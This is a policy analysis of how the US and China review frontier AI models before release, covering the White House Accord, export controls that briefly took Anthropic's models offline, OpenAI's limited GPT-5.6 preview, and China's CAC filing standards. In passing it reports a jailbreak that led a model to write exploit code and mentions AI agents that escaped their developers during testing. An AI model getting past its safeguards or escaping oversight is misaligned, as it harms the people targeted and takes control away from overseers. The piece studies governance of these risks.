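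The framework also seems to leave out open-weight models. Campus Technology describes it as covering state-of-the-art proprietary models, and *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) likewise describes a review of models whose developers keep their code private. The order itself does not distinguish between open-weight and proprietary models. If these accounts are right, a developer could publish the weights of a model as good at hacking as a covered one without review.

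*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source and smaller developers were mostly absent from the White House's briefings too. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, arguing that secrecy favours the largest companies. A small company that doesn't know the terms will struggle to prepare its model for the tests or decide whether to volunteer.

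Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, is suing to obtain the text. It first received 132 pages of records, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026) mocked the redactions in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October, the government said that it was withholding another 60 pages in full, but it had to supply an index of them. *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises the index.

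The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government is withholding it partly under an exemption for classified national-security information, so at least part of it is presumably classified. The index also lists 28 messages to AI developers, nearly all emails, naming trusted partners whom the government had cleared for early access to a covered model. The messages run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before they finished the framework. The partners' names came from confidential customer lists that developers had given to the National Cyber Director's office.

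These messages are the best public evidence of how the review works. Allen, writing for Protect Democracy, claims that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The index gives some support to the claim about customers, since the government was approving who would get a model early. The index doesn't show that the government used the framework to forbid a release, and the order gives the government no power to do so.

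There is a reasonable case for some secrecy. Publishing the NSA's benchmark could reveal which hacking techniques the agency considers valuable and let developers train models to do well or badly on it. Semafor's *View* column defends the White House by arguing that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so there is little to hide, and that the real use of the process is to show the government what is coming. But neither argument is a reason to keep the public from knowing which kinds of models the framework covers or what happens after a bad result, because the government could publish those rules without disclosing any test questions.

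### What the security agencies can test

The NSA breaks into foreign networks and helps defend American ones, so it can judge whether a model's hacking would be useful against a real target. It can also compare a model's techniques with ones that outsiders have never seen. Its double role creates a conflict of interest, because a model that finds unknown software flaws endangers American companies but could also be a tool for the agency. Asia Society expects the NSA to insist on a major say in how and when developers release such models, although the order gives it a say only over which models are covered.

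The National Cyber Director's office, part of the White House, coordinates policy. It played a large part in drafting the order and deals with developers over trusted partners. But it normally works on network defence and ransomware, and Asia Society doubts that it is a natural leader for the broader problem. CISA knows the weaknesses of civilian networks from experience. In August, the White House was still deciding what CISA and NIST would each do in the evaluations.

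The Energy Department has the most specialised testers. Its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have run classified tests on Anthropic's models. That testing led them to work with the company on a safeguard, classifiers that detect dangerous nuclear requests. Other developers are learning the method through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

| Body | What it contributes to testing | What it can do with the result |
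|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Tests of national-security risks, including cyber, biology and chemistry; versions with fewer safeguards | Advise developers and other agencies |
| NSA | Classified benchmark for hacking | Designate a model as covered |
| National Cyber Director | Coordination, rather than model testing | Shape policy and help choose trusted partners |
| CISA | Knowledge of civilian networks | Advise the NSA; issue directives on federal network security |
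| Energy Department's nuclear agency and laboratories | Classified nuclear and radiological tests | Advise developers and help build filters |

An agency can still influence a release by persuading the developer or someone in the White House who has other means of pressure. But according to Transformer, CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on the administration's decision to restrict Anthropic's models. The table also has no row for how a model behaves when nobody has asked it to do harm. CAISI may examine this under its agreements, but the June order doesn't require anyone to do so. The escaped agents of summer 2026 made the problem more urgent than it had seemed when Trump signed the order.

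### The White House Accord

The administration responded to those escapes by asking the companies to supervise themselves. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company promises internal controls that monitor its models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for any attempt to get into systems without permission. An internal team checks that the controls work, an external auditor assesses them independently, and a board committee receives reports from both.

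The Accord adds monitoring during training, which the June order does not cover. A review just before release comes too late for a model that breaks out while its developer is still testing it, as models from OpenAI and Anthropic did that summer. The Accord also covers both behaviour and capability.

Under the Accord, however, auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and no public agency gains the power to test a model or delay its release. The Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Its text says only that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". A company could therefore release a model despite a critical audit and face no penalty under the Accord.

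An external auditor is better than none, but the company hires it. Developers can also limit what outside evaluators see or stop using them, according to the Associated Press. The Accord's four layers don't mention a role for government testing, and Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil-rights group, asked the news agency what that role is if companies are setting up or hiring their own evaluators.

The companies had few deadlines until 3 December, when administration officials met the signatories and announced some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to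 review compliance. The Accord was therefore still mostly a plan in early December. None of the deadlines is tied to a model launch, so a company could release a new frontier model before its auditor had started work.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. The other members he named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

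The Force has political authority that CAISI lacks. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Ferguson can investigate companies for unfair or deceptive practices, as the FTC was already doing with several AI developers. But none of the four runs CAISI or NIST, so the civilian testers would have to advise the group from outside. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told the Associated Press that appointing Clayton and Michael means treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

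The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due around 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. At its first meeting in late October, it discussed how to apply existing laws, including liability laws. In early November, the Justice Department set up its own task force to work with Clayton. That task force is meant to protect American AI from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), and it has no stated role in testing models.

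Clayton gave some idea of what his group may recommend in an interview on 17 October. He said that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat" and that a company is responsible if its product hacks a website. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the Force was considering mandatory incident reporting so that companies and agencies could respond together. That would be a legal duty, unlike anything in the Accord, and it could show evaluators which failures their tests had missed. But companies would report only after an incident, which might come months after release. Clayton also said that he didn't want to hold developers back, and he did not propose that any agency should approve models before release.

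## What happened when Washington held back two companies' models in 2026?

In June 2026, the US government held back models from two companies, although no law required developers to get approval before releasing a model. The Commerce Department used export-control law against Anthropic, which took its two newest models offline for 18 days. White House officials then asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, and the public got it about two weeks later.

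### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June, a week after Trump signed his order on voluntary review. Fable 5 was for the public and had filters meant to block any request that might help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. None found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to help with a wide range of harmful requests.

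At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

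Lutnick's letter did not describe the danger. The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Amazon's researchers got past Fable's safeguards and had the model identify several software flaws, and that in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's first statement had left out the exploit code and mentioned only the discovery of minor flaws that were already known. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon operable.

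Anthropic answered that weaker models could do the same. It reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the exploit code, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. The disagreement is therefore about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do. If Anthropic's comparison is right, the examples in Amazon's report show almost no added risk. Officials may have feared that the same technique would unlock more of Mythos's abilities, but Anthropic says it didn't. Outsiders can't check either side's claims against CAISI's unpublished tests.

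CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before it went offline, and the testing seems to have had little effect on the decision. Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among people close to the president, including Sacks, chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders, and says Lutnick played a smaller part. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. This account relies partly on unnamed sources and on reporting by Politico.

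In the official account, the testers played a larger role. Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office. At a House hearing in July, he said the letter followed from "our evaluation of the risks", according to S&P Global (2026), and not from a phone call by Amazon's chief executive. When members asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Both accounts could be true if CAISI supplied an assessment and others decided what to conclude from it. Kessler is not quoted as saying CAISI recommended the restriction. He also said no other department had reviewed the letter, although the State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications.

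Lutnick lifted the controls in two stages. On 26 June he let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, about 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests in ordinary programming. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old ones, the order of 12 June is harder to justify, but CAISI's opinion is public only through Anthropic, the company it was testing.

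Anthropic also made promises that went well beyond the jailbreak. Lutnick wrote in his 30 June letter, seen by Reuters, that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on releases of "future models" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Anthropic described these commitments in more detail, saying it would give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to help the testers, and computing power for government research.

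### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The OpenAI case began while Anthropic's models were still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June, citing an unnamed source, that two White House offices, those of the National Cyber Director and the president's science adviser, had asked the company to offer GPT-5.6 first to partners the government had approved. OpenAI confirmed the request the next day in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), but said only that it had told the government who the partners were. It added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default.

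No one publicly cited a jailbreak this time. Axios's source said the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, and OpenAI's results support the comparison. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets towards using a software flaw to run its own code on the target. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, scored 73.5%, against 74.2% for Mythos Preview and 78% for Mythos 5.

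But OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rates the model High for hacking, one level below the company's top threshold, Critical. The model fell short of Critical because, in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working exploit on its own. The government had no public threshold to compare with this rating, since the agencies were still working on the classified benchmark that Trump had ordered on 2 June.

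The White House offices made a request and cited no legal power. Tom's Hardware, citing unnamed sources, reported that Lutnick called Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and warned him not to release the model without approval from government agencies. Axios's source gave a milder account, saying Lutnick wanted to be sure the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Altman had just watched the same official take a rival's product off the market, so he had good reason to agree. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Axios's source also said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the Anthropic order.

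CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July an unnamed source told Axios that the administration had approved the release. A White House official denied this, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July and did not mention any approval in its announcement.

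It isn't clear what, if anything, OpenAI had to change. OpenAI reported that Sol's safeguards blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful cyber activity as those of earlier models, but it didn't attribute the increase to the government. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had scheduled two more weeks of human testing before launch, so the government may not account for the whole delay.

The White House's denial is probably legally correct, since OpenAI never needed a licence, but it fits less well with how other officials talked. A week earlier, Lutnick had posted that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

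### How export-control law became a way to block a release

Export-control law requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software or technology abroad. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains two features that also give the law force inside the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as sending it to that person's home country. BIS can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately and without public rulemaking. BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

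Neither feature lets the government forbid Americans to use a model. Americans lost access to Fable 5 because Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from other users. A developer that verified its customers' citizenship could presumably have kept serving Americans, so the government's power to block a release this way depends partly on how companies sign up their users.

The legal basis is also doubtful. Lutnick cited two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second covers an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the model's reported hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk, but it knows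 of no precedent for applying the second provision to all foreigners, whatever their country.

It is also unclear whether using a model online counts as an export. The user sends a question and receives an answer, while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS advised companies that using cloud software remotely was not an export. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to bring remote access under export control, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

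The government could argue that access to a model is a controlled export because foreign developers can copy the model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule excludes the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it. If that possibility doesn't make the program a controlled export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make access to a model one. Rozenshtein suggests that some individual answers could count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build cyberattack tools, but Lutnick's letter applied to the models as a whole.

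Even if its legal basis were firmer, export control would be an odd way to manage the risk of releasing a model, because it depends on who receives the technology. The letter did not stop an American criminal from using Fable 5, but a Canadian programmer needed a licence, as did Anthropic's foreign employees, including any who could have helped repair the safeguards.

The law also sets no safety threshold. Lutnick did not say how capable a model or how serious a jailbreak had to be before he would act, so Anthropic couldn't know in advance what would satisfy him. The industry has no agreed scale for jailbreaks either. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very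 low on the first criterion. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would at least know what the limits were.

### What customers lost

Legion, a startup that makes software for lawyers and employs developers in Canada, had been building Fable 5 into its products when it lost access along with everyone else. It sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and argued among other things that export law did not cover models in the cloud. It claimed that each day of the restriction disrupted its product and operations. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week after Legion sued.

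The order also took Mythos 5 away from people who were using it to defend software. Selected American organisations got it back after two weeks, but at the end of June Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners, including those abroad. OpenAI complained that the limited preview of GPT-5.6 also kept that model from cyber defenders. Anthropic's older models stayed available throughout, which limited these losses.

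### Quick action or licensing without rules?

Defenders say the government acted quickly on a credible warning. In Sacks's account, the administration first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the letter was a last resort. Anthropic's statement that evening mentioned only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and did not mention such a request. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export lawyer Loveless argues for the government's side that export controls have always covered intangible technology that has both civilian and military uses. A public rule would have taken much longer, and an attacker could have used the jailbreak in the meantime.

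Critics see the government's intervention as licensing without rules. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that the administration was making major policy in private letters to individual companies. Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, nobody could release a frontier model, because all current safeguards have such weaknesses. The R Street Institute, a think tank, argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That objection is weaker for closed models, because Anthropic's servers were such a chokepoint and the controls took effect within hours.

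Some critics also suspected a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had already blacklisted the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the letter. The government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking capabilities. Its request to OpenAI two weeks later makes it less likely that a grudge was the only motive, but it still treated the companies unequally, sending OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order three days after its own.

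The critics have the better case on procedure. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair process based on technical facts. An established evaluator could have taken Amazon's report and tried the same task on other public models before anyone decided on a recall. The comparison need not have taken long, because Anthropic had already made a first one by the evening the letter arrived. If the evaluator had found that Fable 5 gave attackers something other public models did not, the government would have had a much stronger case for its order.

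CAISI's tests came before both restrictions ended, so they may have helped persuade officials to lift them. But no published rule defined a passing result. At the July hearing, a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's distribution if they didn't follow the order's voluntary process.

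## What does China check before a model is released, and what does it leave out?

China has had a standing procedure for chatbots since 2023, while the US government had none for deciding about Fable 5 or GPT-5.6. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public has to test it and file the written results with the CAC. The tests deal mostly with what the model says about politics, society and other people. They don't measure whether it can break into a network or help someone make a pathogen. A developer that only publishes weights probably doesn't have to file.

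### Who has to file

The duty comes from China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which the CAC issued with six other agencies. The Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China, including through an API, a connection that lets other companies' software send requests to the model. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The phrase is vague, but it surely covers a chatbot that millions of people ask about the news.

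The agencies can inspect a provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. If no other law sets a penalty, they can issue a warning or order a correction, and they can suspend the service if the provider refuses to comply or the case is serious. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking it.

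Companies wait for the CAC's approval because of how regulators have applied Article 17, whose text doesn't say they must. In ChinaTalk's 2026 interview *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, says that in 2023 companies held models back for three to six months while regulators wrote the rules and worked through the first applications. He says those approvals were essentially licences and that filing has since become more like registration, although it still takes companies a lot of staff time.

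### From the question bank to the CAC

In February 2024, China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, translated the duty into tests. Its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) sets out what companies should measure and submit when they file. Most of its numbers reappear in a national standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The national standard is recommended rather than mandatory, as the "GB/T" in its number, GB/T 45654-2025, indicates. But according to its introduction, it supports filing, so a company that ignored it would presumably have to satisfy the CAC in some other way.

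Taken together, the two documents and Sheehan's account give this procedure:

1. The company checks its training data. It can't use a source if more than 5% of the sampled material is illegal or "unhealthy". Staff then read at least 4,000 items from the collected data, and at least 96% of them must be acceptable. Software checks at least a tenth of the data, with a minimum of 98%.
2. The company writes its own test questions. The main bank needs at least 2,000. Two smaller banks, of at least 500 each, contain questions that the model must refuse and questions that it must answer.
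3. It tests the model on random samples from these banks. In the main test, at least 90% of the answers must be free of 31 listed risks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden questions and no more than 5% of the permitted ones.
4. It writes a report. Under TC260's 2024 rules, a company can hire an outside assessor. If it does the work itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts of the assessment must sign.
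5. It submits the results to the CAC and gives officials accounts and API access so that they can try the model themselves. Sheehan says that companies have not had to hand over the weights.

Suppose a company tests a chatbot using a bank of 2,000 questions. Staff review its answers to 1,000 questions drawn at random and find 930 acceptable, or 93%. Software checks its answers to another sample of 1,000 and accepts 945, or 94.5%. Both results are above the required 90%. The company then asks 300 forbidden questions, and the model refuses 288, above the minimum of 285. It also refuses 12 of 300 permitted questions, below the limit of 15. The model has passed these tests, even though staff found that 70 of its answers contained material that the standard counts as a risk.

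The 90% is an average over all the risks, and the standard sets no minimum for any one risk. If the bank has 50 questions on a given risk, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A model could fail all 25 and lose only 2.5 percentage points. That may be tolerable for rude or biased answers, where the harm grows with their number, but it would be a poor rule for weapons, where one correct answer to the right question could be enough to cause serious harm.

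Without the bank of permitted questions, a company could get a perfect refusal score by making a model that declined to discuss anything political. The bank must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", along with gender and health, so the standard pushes companies towards the harder task of building a model that answers such questions acceptably.

The company writes the test questions and grades the answers, so it has the same conflict of interest as an American developer that tests its own model. The CAC can access the model itself, which gives some protection against generous grading. Outsiders have less evidence. The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese releases, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), although companies may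 have tested others privately.

It is also unclear what happens to a company that falls short. TC260 lets a company report that its service only partially meets the requirements, if it explains why and how it plans to meet them. The document doesn't say whether the CAC should accept such a report.

### The 31 risks

The standard sorts the risks into five categories and requires at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two categories and at least 20 for each risk in the others.

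| Category | Risks | Minimum questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | 400 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 | Ethnicity, belief, region, gender, age |
| Commercial violations | 5 | 100 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | 140 | Privacy, defamation, harm to health |
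| Failings in sensitive services | 2 | 40 | Inaccurate or useless medical or financial information |

The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, of which 850 (75%) concern political and social content or discrimination. The company can divide the other 870 questions in a bank of 2,000 as it likes. The bank of forbidden questions has a similar emphasis, since it needs to cover only the 17 risks in the first two categories.

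The 31 risks do not include cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or a model escaping human control. A company could still ask the model about nerve agents under "endangering national security" or harm to another person's health, but it doesn't have to. Even then, the test would show only whether the model gave a forbidden answer, not whether the answer would work or what the model could do if its refusals were reduced.

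The 2025 standard does have ordinary cybersecurity requirements. To protect the service from hackers, companies must audit their code, look for backdoors in the model and watch for attacks on it. These requirements don't make companies measure how much the service could help a hacker.

In its 2024 document, TC260 told companies to watch for AI that could deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and for models that could help write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. But this instruction is in chapter 4, and the assessment that companies submit covers only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could complete it without measuring any of these risks. The six chapters of the 2025 standard don't repeat the instruction.

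### A developer who only publishes weights

The Measures apply to providers, defined as organisations or people that use generative AI to provide generative AI services. Someone who downloads a model's weights runs the model on their own machine, and the developer generates nothing for them. Article 2 also excludes companies and research institutions that develop generative AI but have not provided a service to the mainland public. The law firm Han Kun (2023) also read the Measures as covering only services for the domestic public, not research or internal use.

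On the natural reading, a developer who publishes weights and offers no public service in China has no duty to file. A regulator could argue that a public download is a way of offering a service, because the definition of a provider includes services offered through APIs "and other means". But the regulator would still have to explain how a file that generates nothing until somebody runs it is a service for generating content.

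Most of the well-known Chinese developers of open-weight models also run chatbots or APIs in China, and they have to file for those services. But the Measures don't require them to file before uploading a model's weights. The law doesn't stop a company from publishing a new model first and opening its chatbot later.

The duty can instead fall on whoever uses the weights. A Chinese startup that builds a public chatbot on a downloaded model becomes a provider and has to file. TC260's 2024 document also said that a service based on someone else's foundation model must use one already filed with the authorities. This gave developers a commercial reason to file, since other companies couldn't lawfully build on their models otherwise. That rule is also missing from the six chapters of the 2025 standard. Even if it had been kept, it would not have affected users in other countries or those who never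 offered a service.

### The regulators and the testers

The CAC's checks reflect its purpose. Its director, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department, as Asia Society notes. The CAC reports to a party commission on which Cai Qi, one of Xi Jinping's closest associates, has a senior role. A warning about a model could therefore reach the top leadership quickly. For technical work, the CAC can draw on CNCERT/CC, the national network emergency response centre, which also helped draft the filing standard.

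The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) writes technical standards, promotes the industry, and has research centres that can run tests. The Ministry of Public Security investigates cybercrime and supervises companies' network security. The Ministry of State Security handles intelligence. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that its minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September 2026 that advanced American models, including Mythos, could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The two security ministries probably know best what a dangerous cyberattack looks like, but the filing procedure doesn't give them a test to run.

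China presents the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) abroad as its counterpart to the British and American institutes. CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) explain in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that it only slightly resembles those institutes. It is a network of existing institutions and doesn't test models itself. It mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Its listed telephone number and address are at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where several of its leading experts work.

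The Chinese government hasn't decided who should do the testing, and Singer and colleagues argue that the network let it avoid choosing among competing institutions. The network also gave a platform to people who had worried about catastrophic risks for years, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Its leaders say they have the government's support, which Singer and colleagues find credible, but the exact relationship is unclear. By June 2025, the network had not turned its international role into rigorous safety testing in China.

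Three of its members do test models: the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under MIIT. Some of their tests look for answers that would harm China's image. Others resemble Western dangerous-capability evaluations, for example by checking whether a model could advise on how to make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues caution that the quality of this work is sometimes hard to judge.

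The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest in setting out how developers should respond to test results. In July 2025 it published a risk-management framework for frontier models with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Under the framework, a model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a more controlled release, and if it crosses a "red line", development or deployment must stop. The laboratory published its first tests under the framework the same month, covering risks including hacking, biological and chemical threats, deception and self-replication. It reported that no model had crossed a red line. The models it tested are now old, and developers have no legal duty to follow the framework if a model crosses either line.

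The same laboratory and Tsinghua University helped draft TC260's 2024 filing rules, so China's specialists in frontier risk were already advising on the procedure that leaves those risks out. The developers Alibaba and Baidu helped draft both the filing rules and the national standard, and DeepSeek also helped draft the standard.

### Towards frontier risks

Official documents have increasingly addressed these dangers. In September 2024, TC260 published an AI Safety Governance Framework under the CAC's guidance. It said that future AI might obtain resources on its own, copy itself and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Version 2.0, from September 2025, added that a model's intelligence might first make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap. It also covers misuse for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and introduces a system for grading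 risks. Asia Society calls it the closest thing China has to an official list of frontier risks.

But the framework didn't change the filing tests. The text of the national standard was already final when version 2.0 appeared, and the standard took effect six weeks later with the same 31 content risks. A company must score at least 90% on those risks, but the filing rules set no pass mark for hacking or loss of control.

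In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk and say users should keep the final decision on what an agent does on its own. They therefore cover behaviour as well as content, whereas the American order of June 2026 left behaviour out. But a duty to improve is hard to enforce unless someone defines how much improvement is enough and measures it.

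In July, one of MIIT's research centres invited companies and experts to help build a national safety benchmark because it found existing frameworks inadequate. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) lists six dimensions: content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard, which the centre helped draft, has the same numbers, so the list of risks is very likely the same. The new part is the method, which adds automated stress tests and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Neither hacking ability nor biological weapons is among the six dimensions.

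The CAC has acted against AI-assisted hacking at least once outside the filing standard. During a 2026 campaign against problems in AI applications, it had the developer MiniMax add safeguards against generating malicious code, according to Sheehan. Such safeguards may stop a casual user, but the CAC can't learn from them how capable the model is.

More rules may follow. A Foreign Ministry official said in August that China was speeding up research for a broader AI law, and in early November the country's main economic planning agency said the same about new safety standards.

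### Export control again

China's most specific rules on dangerous capabilities, like Washington's, concern exports. On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those whose export is banned or requires a licence. The ministries allowed a month for comments on the draft, but exporters have had to register covered transfers since the day it appeared. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) identifies no earlier revision with such an interim system and suggests that Beijing is collecting data before deciding what to license.

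The draft would ban the export of AI that has high success rates at writing and running malicious code, evading defences, escaping from closed test environments and copying itself, according to Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*. Below that level, a frontier model would need a licence if it met any one of three conditions:

- it has at least two trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
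- its training took at least 10²⁶ mathematical operations;
- it is in the top ten of a Chinese or international ranking.

The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* describes a narrower rule. Its conditions on size and ranking apply to models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger security, the economy or the public.

The second condition uses the same number as California's vetoed SB 1047 and could go out of date in the same way. The ranking condition is less likely to, since the top ten changes with the frontier. But the ministries would have to choose among many rankings, and a popular model isn't necessarily a dangerous one.

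An export rule could cover developers whom the filing rules miss, because weights that anyone can download are also available abroad. But it may not restrain them much, because the draft excludes open-source technology that is already public, and the government has promised streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports. Colville thinks the main question is whether the result will be extra paperwork or a new way of controlling open-source AI. The meaning of "export" is also unsettled. Companies must register when they sell a technology abroad, license it abroad or transfer control of it to a foreign owner, and posting a file for anyone to download doesn't clearly count as any of these.

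The Commerce Ministry cites safety, saying it wants to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control. But export control is no better suited to these goals in China than it was in the United States. A closed model that is good at hacking could still be sold to users inside China without an export licence. Enforcing the ban would also require someone to measure how often a model succeeds at cyberattacks, which companies don't have to do when they file.

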